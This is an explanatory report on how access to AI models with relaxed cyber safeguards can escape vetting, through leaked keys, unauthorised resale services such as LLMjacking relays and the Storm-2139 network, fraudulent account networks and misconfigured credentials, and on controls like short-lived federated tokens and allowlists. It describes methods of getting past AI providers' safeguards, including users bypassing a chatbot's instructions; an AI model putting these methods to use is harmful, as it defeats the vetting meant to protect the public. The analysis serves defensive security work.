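| Number of keys | 0.5% yearly risk per key | 2% yearly risk per key | 5% yearly risk per key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 75 | 31% | 78% | 98% |
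| 200 | 63% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Halving each key's yearly risk of leaking from 2% to 1% only reduces the chance that at least one of 200 keys leaks in a year from 98% to 87%. To keep that chance below 10%, the organisation would have to reduce the yearly risk per key to about one in 1,900, or leave it at 2% and have no more than five keys. Only keys that give access to the relaxed tier count, so a company with hundreds of keys for its chatbots may still be fairly safe if its security team uses very few.

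In practice, keys don't leak independently. If an organisation keeps its 200 keys in 20 files of ten, and the keys in each file leak together, the chance of at least one leak in a year falls to 33%. But the expected number of exposed keys is still four a year, because each leak exposes ten keys.

A provider has to add up the risk across all its customers. If it approved 300 organisations with five relaxed-tier keys each, and each key had a 2% chance of being exposed in a given year, about 30 keys would be exposed annually, or one every couple of weeks. Any one organisation would have less than a 10% chance of a leak that year, so most customers could report that they had never lost a key.

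The harm these exposures can do depends on how long the keys keep working. In the example of 200 keys with a 2% risk, four are exposed in an average year. If each works for another year, outsiders have about four usable keys at any given time. If the owner cancels each key within a day, outsiders have a usable key only about 1% of the time. But a day is still longer than the 15.4 hours GPT-6.2 Astra took to break into Zero Energy in its median run.

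## The resale of access to AI models

Someone who finds a leaked API key can sell access to the model even if they have no use for it themselves. A *reseller* sells people access to a model through accounts or keys that the provider issued to someone else. Some resellers, such as OpenRouter, have the providers' agreement. Others don't, and can turn a few leaked keys into a service that anyone can pay to use.

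### One address in front of many keys

An unauthorised reseller collects keys or accounts, checks which ones work and puts them behind a single server. A buyer pays for the server's address and a password. When the buyer sends a prompt, the server forwards it to the AI provider with one of the collected keys and passes the answer back.

Buyers send their requests through the reseller's server, so they never see the key. The provider's records show the account that owns the key and the server's network address, but they don't identify the buyer. The owner can stop a lone thief by cancelling the key, but a reseller's server switches to another one, and the buyers may not notice.

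Willison (2026) summarises an investigation in which Matt Lenhard found that Chinese resellers mostly use open-source programs with a legitimate purpose, spreading requests across several credentials. An honest company with many accounts might run the same programs, so using them is not necessarily a sign of crime.

### From LLMjacking to a marketplace

In May 2024 the cloud security company Sysdig reported an attack it called *LLMjacking*, the use of stolen credentials to run large language models at the victim's expense. The intruders broke into a system through a known flaw in Laravel, a toolkit for building websites, and stole cloud credentials. They then tried to reach Claude through the victim's account. Their tools could test credentials for ten AI services and find out what each credential allowed without sending a real prompt.

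Sysdig inferred that the thieves meant to sell access because their software put many accounts behind one server. It estimated that a victim could lose over $46,000 a day in the worst case, if the thief used the full Claude 2 quota in four regions around the clock. Supposedly for privacy, the software also avoided AWS keys whose owners logged prompts, so logging prompts may make a customer less attractive to this kind of reseller.

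Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) describes one of these businesses in more detail. The seller charged $30 for 30 days of access. The server's status page showed 36 keys, 32 of them for OpenAI, and 18 people using the service at the time. The server had handled 132,651 prompts in about four and a half days, or about one every three seconds.

The status page showed a value of $21,868 for this usage, with every token (a word or part of a word) priced at the cheaper input rate. Sysdig used the average of the input and output rates and estimated almost $50,000. The lower figure is probably closer, because exchanges averaged about 16,700 tokens and models at the time usually wrote much shorter answers. Even at that figure, the service was using about $4,800 worth of access a day. At $1 a day per subscriber, the seller would have needed about 4,800 subscribers to cover the cost, so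 the low price makes sense only if the keys' owners were paying.

Claude models on AWS accounted for about two thirds of all the tokens, and the page listed only one AWS key. The seller may have used up other AWS keys earlier in the period, but a few credentials can evidently supply most of a public service, so one key from a relaxed workspace could serve many strangers.

Sysdig found more than 20 of these servers. Many of the people it saw sharing access belonged to online communities that wanted sexual content or characters for role-playing. The sellers also added new models quickly, and one server offered DeepSeek-V3 within days of its launch.

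By early 2026 the trade had a marketplace. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) describes Operation Bizarre Bazaar, a campaign that the security company Pillar Security had investigated. The campaign's operators scanned the internet for AI servers that required no login, tested what each one could do, and resold access through Telegram and Discord for PayPal or cryptocurrency payments. Morin, who works for Sysdig, concludes that misusing someone else's AI system no longer takes technical skill, since a buyer can pay for ready-to-use access. The post gives no sales figures or prices, so it doesn't show how large the marketplace was.

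In November 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre warned about illegal API resellers and linked their trade to actual attacks. Martin reports that organisations in several sectors had told the agency about incidents involving automated hacking tools originally written for red teams. The agency said that, of these tools, one called Artex was getting the most attention.

In its warning, the agency didn't specify how many of these attackers bought resold access and how many ran open models. It did say that the tools gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. This suggests that most of them gained little from relaxed safeguards, although such a general description could easily miss a few well-equipped attackers.

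### Relay services in China

The largest resale market that researchers have described serves people who mostly want help with ordinary work. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in mainland China, so developers there buy it through relay services, known in Chinese as "transfer stations". *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) found that customers included students, professors, tech workers and hobbyists. Sellers operate openly enough for community pages to rank them by price and reliability.

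Resellers typically charge 1 yuan for usage that officially costs $1, and discounts range from 70 to 90 percent. According to Qian, they get cheap access by collecting free trial credit, buying other people's unused quotas, exploiting corporate and educational discounts, and splitting flat-rate subscriptions among several buyers. Some accounts come from stolen credit cards, but Qian couldn't establish how many. Willison adds that Lenhard found resellers sending prompts through companies' unprotected customer-support chatbots.

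Most resold access involves no stolen API key. A company could keep all its keys secret and still supply a reseller if an employee sold the unused part of a subscription or if a support bot answered any question.

Some sellers also cut costs by cheating their customers. Researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security compared answers from 17 unofficial services with those from the official ones. As Qian recounts, access sold as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37.00% on a medical test, while Google's own service scored 83.82%. A gap that wide is hard to explain unless the seller was substituting a weaker model, which a buyer can't easily detect from a single answer.

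The relay can also keep a copy of every prompt and answer. Chinese developers told Qian that the real profit comes from selling these records, for example as training data, and that cheap access only serves to attract customers. Qian could not verify that sellers do this systematically. Even so, the risk should worry a security tester who uses a relay to save money, because an unknown company could learn how to break into a client's unpatched mail server from a prompt about it.

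The trade is hard to shut down because few sellers run all of it. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes separate businesses that open accounts in bulk, supply phone numbers for sign-up checks, trade unused quotas and make fake credentials. If a provider bans one relay's accounts, the suppliers and customers remain, and Qian says a new relay can open within hours.

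*How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that Anthropic says it uses identity verification and other detection systems against unauthorised access, and that it works to disrupt proxy networks. The same article describes Claude accounts on sale through the shopping site Taobao and on Telegram. Resale prices remain far below official ones, which suggests that these measures haven't made supply scarce, though sellers could keep prices low even if supply were scarce by substituting weaker models.

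### Networks of fraudulent accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI labs of using resold access to copy its models through *distillation*, in which a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. According to Anthropic, the labs got around its ban on commercial use in China by sending their traffic through proxy services (Fortune, 2026). One group of accounts, which Anthropic called a "hydra cluster", spread requests across many API keys and cloud platforms.

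Anthropic counted more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts under a single proxy network. In April a White House memo similarly alleged that tens of thousands of proxy accounts were used in "industrial-scale" campaigns. Qian thinks the labs using these networks send their traffic through a much bigger market that exists mainly for ordinary developers. In Qian's view, Anthropic and the White House were wrong to treat the networks as something a few labs had built for themselves.

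Fortune's account of services that resell access fits this view, but the two explanations can both be true. A lab could buy from an ordinary relay and also pay someone to open accounts for it. The difference matters to a provider deciding whom to ban. If Qian is right, an account that sends one lab's distillation prompts may also send homework questions from several hundred students, which would make its overall traffic look less suspicious than the lab's traffic alone.

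Networks of this size depend on easy sign-ups. If an average account lasted 40 days before the provider banned it, the operator of 20,000 accounts would have to open about 500 new ones a day. Automated sign-ups make that feasible on the default tier, but it would be much harder on a relaxed tier, where an applicant has to show a passport and often evidence of security work. Five hundred extra applications a day would also stand out in a programme like OpenAI's, which in April expected thousands of individual members in total.

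### Storm-2139

The best-documented case of resale is the network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. Microsoft's court papers and several public statements are one side's allegations, but they describe how the trade worked from theft to final use.

Microsoft says its staff noticed in July 2024 that someone was using a customer's stolen API key to make sexualised images of celebrities. They cancelled the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board, and Microsoft began a company-wide response.

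The keys belonged to several customers of the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) says that the victims included companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and that Microsoft doesn't know exactly how the group obtained all the keys. Masada was more definite in a public statement, *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, which says that the group collected credentials its victims had left exposed on public websites. The group probably stole many of the keys by scraping such sites, but the complaint doesn't rule out other methods.

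The group sold a finished service rather than keys. It built a simple program for requesting images from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and a relay server that attached the stolen keys to customers' requests, so customers didn't need to write any code. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the people involved into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them; and users. The providers often offered several levels of service at different prices, which Microsoft hasn't published. An anonymous email to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that one relay had more than 3,500 users, but members of the group were blaming one another at the time, so the figure may be wrong.

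Customers made thousands of harmful images. Many were sexual images of celebrities, made without their consent, and others were violent, misogynistic or hateful. Microsoft traced many of the images through a label its service attaches to the images it generates. An exploit has no such label, so a provider that found one on a criminal's server would find it harder to trace it to a particular account.

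The complaint lists seven users whom Microsoft had not yet fully identified. Four had made images that broke Microsoft's rules, and the other three had used the stolen access but apparently made nothing forbidden. This sample is too small and haphazard to show how many outsiders are malicious in general, but four out of seven is far more than one would expect among Chinese students buying cheap coding help. How much harm resale does depends heavily on what the seller advertises and where.

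Microsoft sued the group in December 2024. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, and the papers became public in January 2025. Microsoft says members then argued over who was to blame, sent tips about one another to its lawyers and posted the lawyers' personal information online. In February it named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It left out a person in Illinois to avoid interfering with a possible criminal case, and said it was preparing to refer people to the police in the United States and elsewhere.

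The complaint asks for damages, the group's profits and a permanent ban on its activities. One of the laws it cites allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. Microsoft alleges at least 2,500 acts, which would come to between $500,000 and $6.25 million. Microsoft might find it difficult to collect that from people in four countries.

Microsoft says in *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a later summary of its cases, that it seized the domains the group used to sell access and that it cut off the group's income. The page mentions arrests or prison sentences in some other cases but not in this one.

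Microsoft ended the use of these particular keys by cancelling and replacing them, about three months before it sued. According to Microsoft's complaint, the group used the keys until at least September 2024, would have continued if they had not been cancelled, and would probably start again if it got new ones. The lawsuit made the business riskier and exposed some of the people in it, but other sellers carried on, since Sysdig published its findings on more than 20 relay servers the month after the case became public.

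### Accounts with a real person's identity

Providers have responded to bulk sign-ups by asking some users for a passport and a selfie, so sellers find people to provide them. Qian reports that agents travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people who will pass the check for accounts that others will use. Qian's evidence is informal conversations and desk research, which shows that the practice probably exists but not how common it is.

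Qian also points to a better-documented precedent. Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project, scans irises to confirm that each user is a different human being. Brokers obtained scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya and sold them for under $30.

If a verified AI account cost about $30, the price would hardly matter to a serious attacker, because it would add less than a fifth to the $168 median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on Zero Energy. Anyone who lent their passport to verify the account would take most of the risk, because the provider's records would identify them.

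These reports concern ordinary accounts, and relaxed tiers require more than an ID check. A rented passport might be enough for an individual tier if the buyer also wrote a plausible description of security work. Anthropic's Red Team Access admits only organisations, so the reseller would need a real security firm or a convincing fake.

The ways of supplying ordinary resale therefore differ a good deal in how well they would work for a relaxed tier:

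| Source of the access | What it would give a buyer who wants relaxed safeguards |
|---|---|
| Free trials, stolen cards and bulk sign-ups | Only the default tier |
| A leaked or stolen key | The relaxed tier, if the key's workspace or project has it |
| An unprotected app or support bot | The relaxed tier, only if the developer runs the app in a relaxed project |
| A hired person's passport | Possibly an individual tier, such as Defense Access or Daybreak Blue |
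| An approved customer who sells access | Whatever tier the customer has |

The cheapest sources of access for resellers, such as free trials, don't include the relaxed tiers. This gives some protection, because resellers can't pool relaxed-tier accounts the way they pool free trials. However, a single approved customer could supply many buyers.

### Whether anyone is reselling relaxed access

None of these investigations documented a sale of access to Anthropic's or OpenAI's relaxed cyber tiers. Almost all the evidence concerns ordinary access, which people buy because it is cheap or because the provider doesn't serve their country. The reported unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview in April involved people in a private forum, and the reports don't mention a sale.

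Some evidence suggests that resellers care whether an account's safeguards are on. One of the key-testing scripts that Sysdig found in 2025 checked the status of the content filters on Azure accounts. That would matter to a thief whose customers wanted sexual content, but much less to one who only wanted to sell cheap text. The script doesn't show that anyone found or sold an account with the filters turned off.

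Storm-2139 comes closer in one respect, because Microsoft offered the whole Azure OpenAI Service only to customers who met its criteria, and the group's customers used access meant for those approved companies. But turning the filters off required a further approval, and Microsoft does not say in its complaint that the stolen keys' owners had it. Microsoft also describes its filters rejecting the users' prompts, which suggests that at least some of the keys had the standard safeguards.

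The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because relaxed tiers are new and outsiders can rarely recognise one. Sysdig could count the keys on a reseller's status page, but the page didn't show which workspace or project each key belonged to. Anthropic and OpenAI could check this for keys they have cancelled, but neither has published a figure.

If a researcher bought access and sent a request that the default tier refuses, the result would be hard to interpret because of the model substitution that CISPA found. A working exploit in the answer might have come from a project with relaxed safeguards, or from an open-weight model that the seller was passing off as a more expensive one. Similarly, a seller who advertises "unrestricted" access to a famous model may lack both approval for that access and the model itself.

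A reseller might also sell relaxed access without knowing it. On OpenAI's older models, a project's highest Daybreak tier is the default, so the reseller's customers could receive it without asking. If, for illustration, one stolen key in 1,000 belonged to a relaxed project, a pool of 36 keys like the one Sysdig described would have about a 3.5% chance of containing at least one such key. Across 20 such pools, the chance would be about 51%.

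A reseller who did recognise such a key would have a reason to keep quiet about it. Selling it to thousands of people at $1 a day would cause unusual traffic and might get the key cancelled within hours. Selling it privately to one ransomware gang could earn more and attract less attention. Researchers mostly study public storefronts, message boards and exposed servers, where a private sale would be least likely to appear.

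## Credentials that expire or work from only one place

Providers can limit the damage from a stolen credential, even if nobody notices the theft, by making credentials expire quickly or work only from the customer's network. If a credential expires within the hour, a reseller has little time to sell access to it. If it works only from the customer's network, the reseller can't use it on a server that relays buyers' requests.

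### How workload identity federation works

The platform that starts a program on a company's servers can often sign a short statement identifying that program. With *workload identity federation*, the program exchanges this statement for a short-lived access token instead of using a stored API key. Anthropic made this generally available in June 2026, according to its *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026).

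Suppose a penetration-testing firm has a program that tests exploits. Under the procedure in Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, an administrator first sets up three things:

- **An issuer** is the service that signs the statements, such as AWS, GitHub or the firm's own login system. The administrator registers its web address, and Anthropic uses the issuer's public keys to check signatures.
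- **A service account** is the identity the program will have at Anthropic. It joins the default workspace automatically, but an administrator has to add it to any other. Since customers can't assign a relaxed tier to the default workspace, a service account reaches the tier only if somebody deliberately adds it.
- **A federation rule** connects the two. It sets out what a statement from this issuer must contain before the program may act as this service account.

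When the program runs, the issuer gives it a statement roughly like this, with the times written out for readability:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example-firm.com",
  "sub": "system:serviceaccount:redteam:exploit-tester",
  "aud": "https://api.anthropic.com",
  "iat": "12:00",
  "exp": "12:10"
}
```

The signed statement gives the issuer, the program, the intended recipient, and the times of issue and expiry. The program sends it to Anthropic with the IDs of the rule, the organisation and the service account. These IDs aren't secret, so the firm can safely store them with its code. The protection comes from the signature, which only the issuer can produce.

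Anthropic checks the signature, the expiry time and the rule's conditions, then returns an access token. The program sends this token in the "Authorization: Bearer" line of each request. Anthropic's software library for calling the API fetches a new token before the old one expires.

The access token is still a bearer credential, and a thief could also steal the signed statement and exchange it for a token. Anthropic's *WIF reference* says that, by default, Anthropic rejects statements with a total lifetime of more than an hour and, if a statement has a serial number, accepts it only once. If a thief uses a copy of such a statement first, the program's own exchange fails and the reason appears in the firm's authentication history. An administrator might not suspect theft, though, because a program that retries with an old statement causes the same error.

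### How long a stolen token lasts

An administrator can set a token lifetime of between one minute and 24 hours. The default is one hour, although Anthropic's setup wizard fills in ten minutes. The statement's remaining time also limits the token:

```
lifetime = the lesser of  (a) the configured lifetime
                          (b) 2 × the time left on the statement
           but never less than 60 seconds
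```

The second limit prevents a token from lasting long after the identity behind it has expired. OpenAI offers federation too, with a stricter limit. Its tokens last at most an hour and never outlive the statement, according to OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*. With Anthropic's default setting of one hour, the two companies' rules compare as follows:

| Time left on the statement | Anthropic token lasts | OpenAI token lasts at most |
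|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 1 hour | 50 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 20 seconds | 60 seconds | 20 seconds |

Five minutes is a realistic lifetime for a statement. Anthropic's *Use WIF with SPIFFE* gives it as the default for SPIRE, a program that issues identities to other programs. The limit on statements also reduces the effect of careless settings. If an administrator configures 24-hour tokens but keeps the one-hour limit on statements, the tokens will last about two hours at most.

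A thief who copies a credential at a random moment can use it, on average, for half its lifetime. That is 84 hours for a seven-day key, 30 minutes for a one-hour token, and five minutes for a ten-minute token. Moving from seven-day keys to one-hour tokens therefore reduces the average time a stolen credential works by a factor of 168.

How much expiry helps depends on what the thief wants to do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours. A seven-day key stolen at a random moment has at least that long left about 91% of the time, while a one-hour token never does. But thirty minutes may be enough for someone who wants a single exploit.

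How much a short lifetime helps also depends on how quickly the thief acts. When Entro published working AWS keys as bait, the fastest attempt to use one came after nine minutes. A ten-minute token leaked at a random point in its lifetime would have expired by then nine times out of ten. A short lifetime wouldn't have stopped the thief who tried decoy credentials ten seconds after taking them, but it would have limited how long they worked.

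Expiry is most useful against credentials that everyone has forgotten. GitGuardian found secrets from 2022 that still worked in January 2026. A seven-day limit would have disabled all of them without anyone having to find the leaks.

### When the thief controls the machine

The 30-minute average applies only if the thief gets a single token. Malware running on the firm's server can request a new statement in the same way as the legitimate program and exchange it for a new token. The single-use check doesn't prevent this, because each statement is new. Over 30 days, the malware could collect 720 one-hour tokens, one after another, and have uninterrupted access.

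Federation still makes this theft less convenient. The malware has to stay on the machine, which gives the firm more chances to find it. Once the firm removes it, the last stolen token normally expires within an hour, whereas a copied seven-day key could keep working for days. Anthropic also records every exchange under the service account, so an administrator could notice if a program that normally makes 25 exchanges a day starts making 50.

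A short lifetime protects much less if the token can create other credentials. Anthropic lets a federation rule grant full administrative access, which includes control over API keys, issuers and most rules. A thief with a token that has this access might register their own issuer, write a rule that trusts it, and keep getting new tokens after the stolen one expired. A program that only sends prompts doesn't need this access, and Anthropic offers a narrower permission that covers little more than calling the model. OpenAI avoids the problem by not accepting federated tokens for its administrative API.

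### Tokens tied to a private key

A server accepts a *sender-constrained token* only if the caller proves that it holds a particular private key. Two internet standards describe ways to do this.

Under RFC 9449, the program creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one. The server issues a token tied to a fingerprint of the public key. With each request, the program uses the private key to sign a short message containing the time and the address it is calling. The server checks that the signature was made with the key pair the fingerprint identifies. Under RFC 8705, the server ties the token to the program's certificate, and the program proves it holds the certificate's private key while setting up the encrypted connection.

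If a token that only works with a private key ends up in a log file, a stranger who reads the file can't use it, because the key was never in the log. Malware on the machine that holds the key can still sign requests with it, and may be able to copy the key if it is stored in an ordinary file. A security chip would prevent the copying, but the malware could still send requests from that machine.

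Anthropic's and OpenAI's federation services both return ordinary bearer tokens. The closest alternative is *mutual TLS*, an OpenAI feature that requires a program to present a certificate as well as its usual key or token. Any API customer can turn it on for a project or the whole organisation, according to OpenAI's *Mutual TLS*. An outsider then can't use a leaked key without an accepted certificate and its matching private key.

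Mutual TLS gives less protection within an organisation. OpenAI checks the certificate and the token separately, so a compromised marketing program with an accepted certificate could use a token stolen from the red team's program. The firm can reduce this risk by accepting only the red team's certificates in the relaxed project. OpenAI doesn't check issuers' lists of revoked certificates, so if someone steals a certificate's private key, the certificate keeps working until it expires or an administrator changes the project's settings.

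### Address allowlists

An *address allowlist* lists the network addresses from which a provider accepts a customer's requests. When a customer turns one on, OpenAI rejects requests from all other addresses, even with a valid key, according to OpenAI's *IP allowlist*. This would stop a reseller from using a leaked key on a relay server, however quickly the reseller found it.

An allowlist doesn't distinguish between people on the same network. OpenAI checks the address from which a request reaches its servers, and hundreds of people may share that address through an office router or a virtual private network (VPN). A contractor with a borrowed key can get through by connecting to the company's VPN, and so can malware on an employee's laptop. An unprotected server like those that Gao and colleagues found behind some iPhone apps would also forward strangers' requests to OpenAI from an approved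 address.

Allowlists can also be too broad. OpenAI permits 50 entries, and each can be a range of addresses. If a firm allows a cloud platform's entire range because its own servers are in it, a thief can rent a server on the same platform and use a stolen credential from an allowed address. A project's own list replaces the organisation's list instead of adding to it, so a strict organisation-wide list would not protect the relaxed project if that project had a loose list of its own.

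OpenAI's API allowlist doesn't cover logins to its developer website, so a thief who stole an organisation owner's browser session might be able to open the settings from anywhere and add an address to the list. OpenAI has a separate, optional allowlist for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu workspaces.

Anthropic offers an IP allowlist on its Enterprise plans. Customers send their IP address ranges to their Anthropic contact or the sales team, as Anthropic's *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting* explains. Leaving out an office or VPN can lock employees out of Claude. Penetration testers who often work at clients' offices would find the allowlist awkward because they would have to send their requests through an approved VPN.

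### Passkeys and attestation

Attackers can also steal logins by *phishing*, in which they collect a user's password and one-time code through a fake login page and immediately use them on the real site. *Phishing-resistant authentication* relies on a secret that users can't type into a fake site and attackers can't capture there and replay.

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that works only on the website it was created for. At each login, the private key signs a fresh challenge, and the browser ties the signature to the address of the site requesting the login. If the user is on a fake site, the signature has the wrong address and the real site rejects it. A passkey is *hardware-backed* if its private key stays on a physical device.

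OpenAI requires individual Daybreak members to turn on Advanced Account Security, a stricter login setting, and to register at least one physical security key. A passkey stored on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager doesn't meet the hardware requirement. OpenAI introduced these rules gradually. Yubico's *OpenAI’s Advanced Account Security program* gave 1 June 2026 as the start date for requiring the stricter setting, which also accepted software passkeys. Biometric Update later reported a hardware deadline of 1 September, and OpenAI now lists 1 October as the deadline for existing members.

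OpenAI uses *device attestation*, a signed statement from a device about what it is, to check that a passkey is on a suitable device. When a member registers a security key, the key provides signed information about its model, which OpenAI verifies. This prevents someone from registering an easily copied software passkey as a hardware one. It doesn't stop a tester from lending the key to a friend or show whether the tester's laptop has malware.

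The attestations in Anthropic's application process are only promises. With device attestation, the provider can check a signature, but the signature covers only the facts the device signed.

The hardware rule also has a gap because it doesn't require members to use a physical key at every login. Members need two secure login methods, and OpenAI lets them use a physical key for one and another eligible passkey for the other. If the second passkey is in a password manager, someone who breaks into the password manager may be able to log in without the physical key.

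Passkeys protect only the login itself, not the session token that the browser stores afterwards or any API key that the owner creates.

An attacker could also get in through account recovery, so OpenAI makes anyone who enters a valid recovery key wait 48 hours before completing the process, which gives the real owner time to notice. Support staff can't bypass the wait or reset the password. A researcher who loses every login method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

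### The providers' rules in December 2026

Anthropic's rules for programs mainly limit how long a credential works. OpenAI's strictest rule for programs limits where it works:

| Access | Credentials for programs | Login rule | Restriction on location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access, until 15 December | API keys that expire within seven days, or short-lived tokens | Multi-factor authentication | None listed |
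| Anthropic Defense Access, from 15 December | No API keys | Phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication | None listed |
| Anthropic Red Team Access and Specialized Access | API keys turned off | Phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication | Organisation-controlled devices and outbound network controls |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue for individuals | None specified | Advanced Account Security with a hardware key | None listed |
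| OpenAI Daybreak for organisations | Project API keys accepted | Separate onboarding process | Optional allowlist |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Cyber | Project API keys accepted | Separate onboarding process | Allowlisted addresses only |

Anthropic's instructions for its two higher tiers are inconsistent. In the application instructions, Anthropic asks organisations to attest that they replace API keys at least every seven days, but in the setup instructions it requires them to turn API keys off. Both requirements could apply if the attestation covers keys elsewhere in the organisation and the setup rule covers only the relaxed workspace. The weekly rule could also be left over from an earlier version of the programme.

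The setup rule is the better guide to what works. Anthropic's software keeps a workspace inactive until it meets the programme's requirements. When a request fails authentication, Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* tells customers to check their login session or federated token, and doesn't mention API keys. Anthropic's help centre also lists a separate article on the programme's security requirements under *Safeguards*. Applicants should read it before planning around weekly keys.

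OpenAI's hardware rule covers individuals, who can apply only for Blue. Organisations can get the more permissive Red tier through a separate process, and Advanced Account Security isn't available for enterprise-managed accounts. Enterprise logins aren't necessarily weaker, since many companies have strict login systems of their own, but OpenAI's published rules are more specific for Blue, the lower-risk tier.

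Suppose a Red project's key leaks and the firm notices three days later. If the key works only with GPT-6 Cyber, a remote thief can't use it without access to an approved network. If it works with GPT-5.6 Cyber and the project has no allowlist, the thief could have three days of access. If an Anthropic customer's one-hour token leaked instead, the thief would have at most an hour of access, provided they had no way to get more tokens.

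OpenAI applies its allowlist to federated tokens as well as API keys, so a customer could combine the two approaches by using tokens that last an hour and work only from its own servers. A thief would then need access to the customer's network, and would have to keep that access to get new tokens.

### Rules that are too broad

A carelessly written federation rule can let strangers get tokens through the normal process. For example, customers of GitHub Actions, a service that runs programs when code changes, normally share one issuer. A valid signature therefore shows only that some GitHub user's program requested the signed statement, so the rule must also check that it was the right program.

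Suppose a firm called Acme stores its code under the GitHub name "acme-corp". Its rule could accept several patterns, where an asterisk stands for any ending:

| Accepted pattern | Who can get a token |
|---|---|
| `repo:acme*` | Any GitHub account whose name starts with "acme", including one a thief has just created |
| `repo:acme-corp/*` | Any of the firm's code repositories |
| `repo:acme-corp/exploit-tester:*` | Any version of the exploit tester's code, including an employee's unreviewed changes |
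| `repo:acme-corp/exploit-tester:ref:refs/heads/main` | Only the main version |

An attacker could get access under the broadest pattern without stealing a credential. With the third pattern, any employee who could add a draft version could make it send their own prompts to the relaxed tier. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* recommends exact matches over broad patterns.

The providers block some of the worst mistakes. Anthropic rejects a rule that checks only the intended recipient. Such a rule would let in anyone who can get a statement from the issuer. OpenAI rejects a pattern that is only an asterisk. But these checks wouldn't catch "acme*", because it is a valid pattern that an administrator could have intended.

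### Keys left behind

Firms that move to federation often keep their old key for a while so that nothing breaks. If a program's settings contain both the key and the federation details, Anthropic's software library uses the key. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* warned that a leftover key "silently shadows federation". The program keeps working, so the administrator may think the move is complete while every request still uses the long-lived key.

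For Defense Access customers, this mistake could become obvious on 15 December, when a program that had supposedly moved to federation would fail if it still used a key in the relaxed workspace. If its key belonged to a workspace without the tier, the program would keep running with standard safeguards and might start getting unexpected refusals. Anthropic recommends running a command that shows which credential is in use, removing the key from every place that supplies it, and then deleting it from the account.

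OpenAI's Codex, by contrast, uses federation ahead of API keys and stored logins if its settings include any part of the federation configuration. If that configuration is incomplete, Codex returns an error instead of silently falling back to the old key. This is safer, but it could interrupt work.

Deleting an unused key still matters, because a thief could use a copy of it. A new expiry policy may not cover old keys. The French AI company Mistral AI lets administrators limit the lifetime of new keys, but its *API key expiration policy* states that existing keys stay as they are, including those that never expire.

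### Weak issuers

Under federation, Anthropic trusts whatever the customer's issuer signs. Someone who steals the issuer's private signing key can write valid statements for any program, each with a new serial number and a suitable expiry time. The thief doesn't need access to the program's machine and can keep getting tokens until the customer withdraws the signing key.

Access may not stop immediately when an issuer removes a compromised key. OpenAI keeps a copy of the issuer's public keys for ten minutes, so it could accept forged statements for up to that long after the removal. Anthropic's copy can be out of date for about a minute. If a customer uploaded the public keys by hand, the compromised one stays valid until somebody updates the settings.

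The program also needs to prove its identity to the issuer. A cloud platform can often recognise a program that it started. But if a program logs in to an outside identity service with a stored password, that password could leak in the same ways as an API key, and the firm would only have moved the long-lived secret to another system.

The warnings about broad rules, leftover keys and weak issuers are based on setup guides and on how the systems work, so they don't show how often these problems occur.

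### The work for small teams and automated jobs

A large company probably has an identity service and staff who know how to configure it, but a freelance bug bounty hunter may have only a laptop. Anthropic's *CLI authentication options* describes a simpler method for individuals, in which a command opens the browser, the user logs in, and the computer stores the credential.

This method uses no API key, but the stored file includes a *refresh token* that can be stolen. The software uses this token to get new access tokens without another login. It restricts the file to the user's own account on the computer, but malware running under that account can usually read it. Someone who works alone on a laptop may therefore not get federation's main advantage, which is having no lasting secret to copy.

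Federation is easier to set up for small teams that already use GitHub Actions or a major cloud platform. Anthropic's wizard creates the issuer, service account and rule in one process and then tests the connection. OpenAI supports a documented list of issuers for its API and asks customers who use other issuers to contact support. Federation for Codex is still in beta, and customers have to request it.

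Federation removes the regular work of replacing keys by hand but adds dependence on another service. A team with five keys that expire weekly has to replace 260 a year, unless it automates the task. Anthropic's library normally requests a new token two minutes before the old one expires, so a program makes about 180 exchanges a day with ten-minute tokens and about 25 with one-hour tokens. If a request fails, the library keeps using the old token until 30 seconds before expiry. An outage of more than about 90 seconds when a token is due for renewal can therefore stop an overnight test.

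If a program restarts and presents a single-use statement that it has already exchanged, Anthropic rejects the statement. The firm should make its issuer produce new statements more often. If the issuer can't do this, an administrator can turn off the single-use check as a last resort. That removes the protection for every rule that uses the issuer, so fixing one unreliable job this way could also expose the exploit-testing program.

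## Limiting a tier within organisations, contractors and products

A bank could open a relaxed tier to the public without anyone stealing a credential. Suppose its security team has Defense Access, and a developer building the bank's public chatbot uses a credential from the team's workspace because it already works. The credential never leaves the bank's server, but every visitor to the website now gets Claude with relaxed cyber safeguards. Neither a short credential lifetime nor an address allowlist would prevent this, because the requests come from the bank.

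If the security team sends 2,000 requests a day and the chatbot sends 30,000, about 94% of the tier's traffic comes from people nobody has vetted. Most will ask about mortgages and overdrafts, so the bank may not notice anything wrong. The developer has probably told the model to discuss only banking, but users can often get around such instructions, as Ibrahim and colleagues did in most of the Android apps they examined by hand.

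### Workspaces, roles and seats

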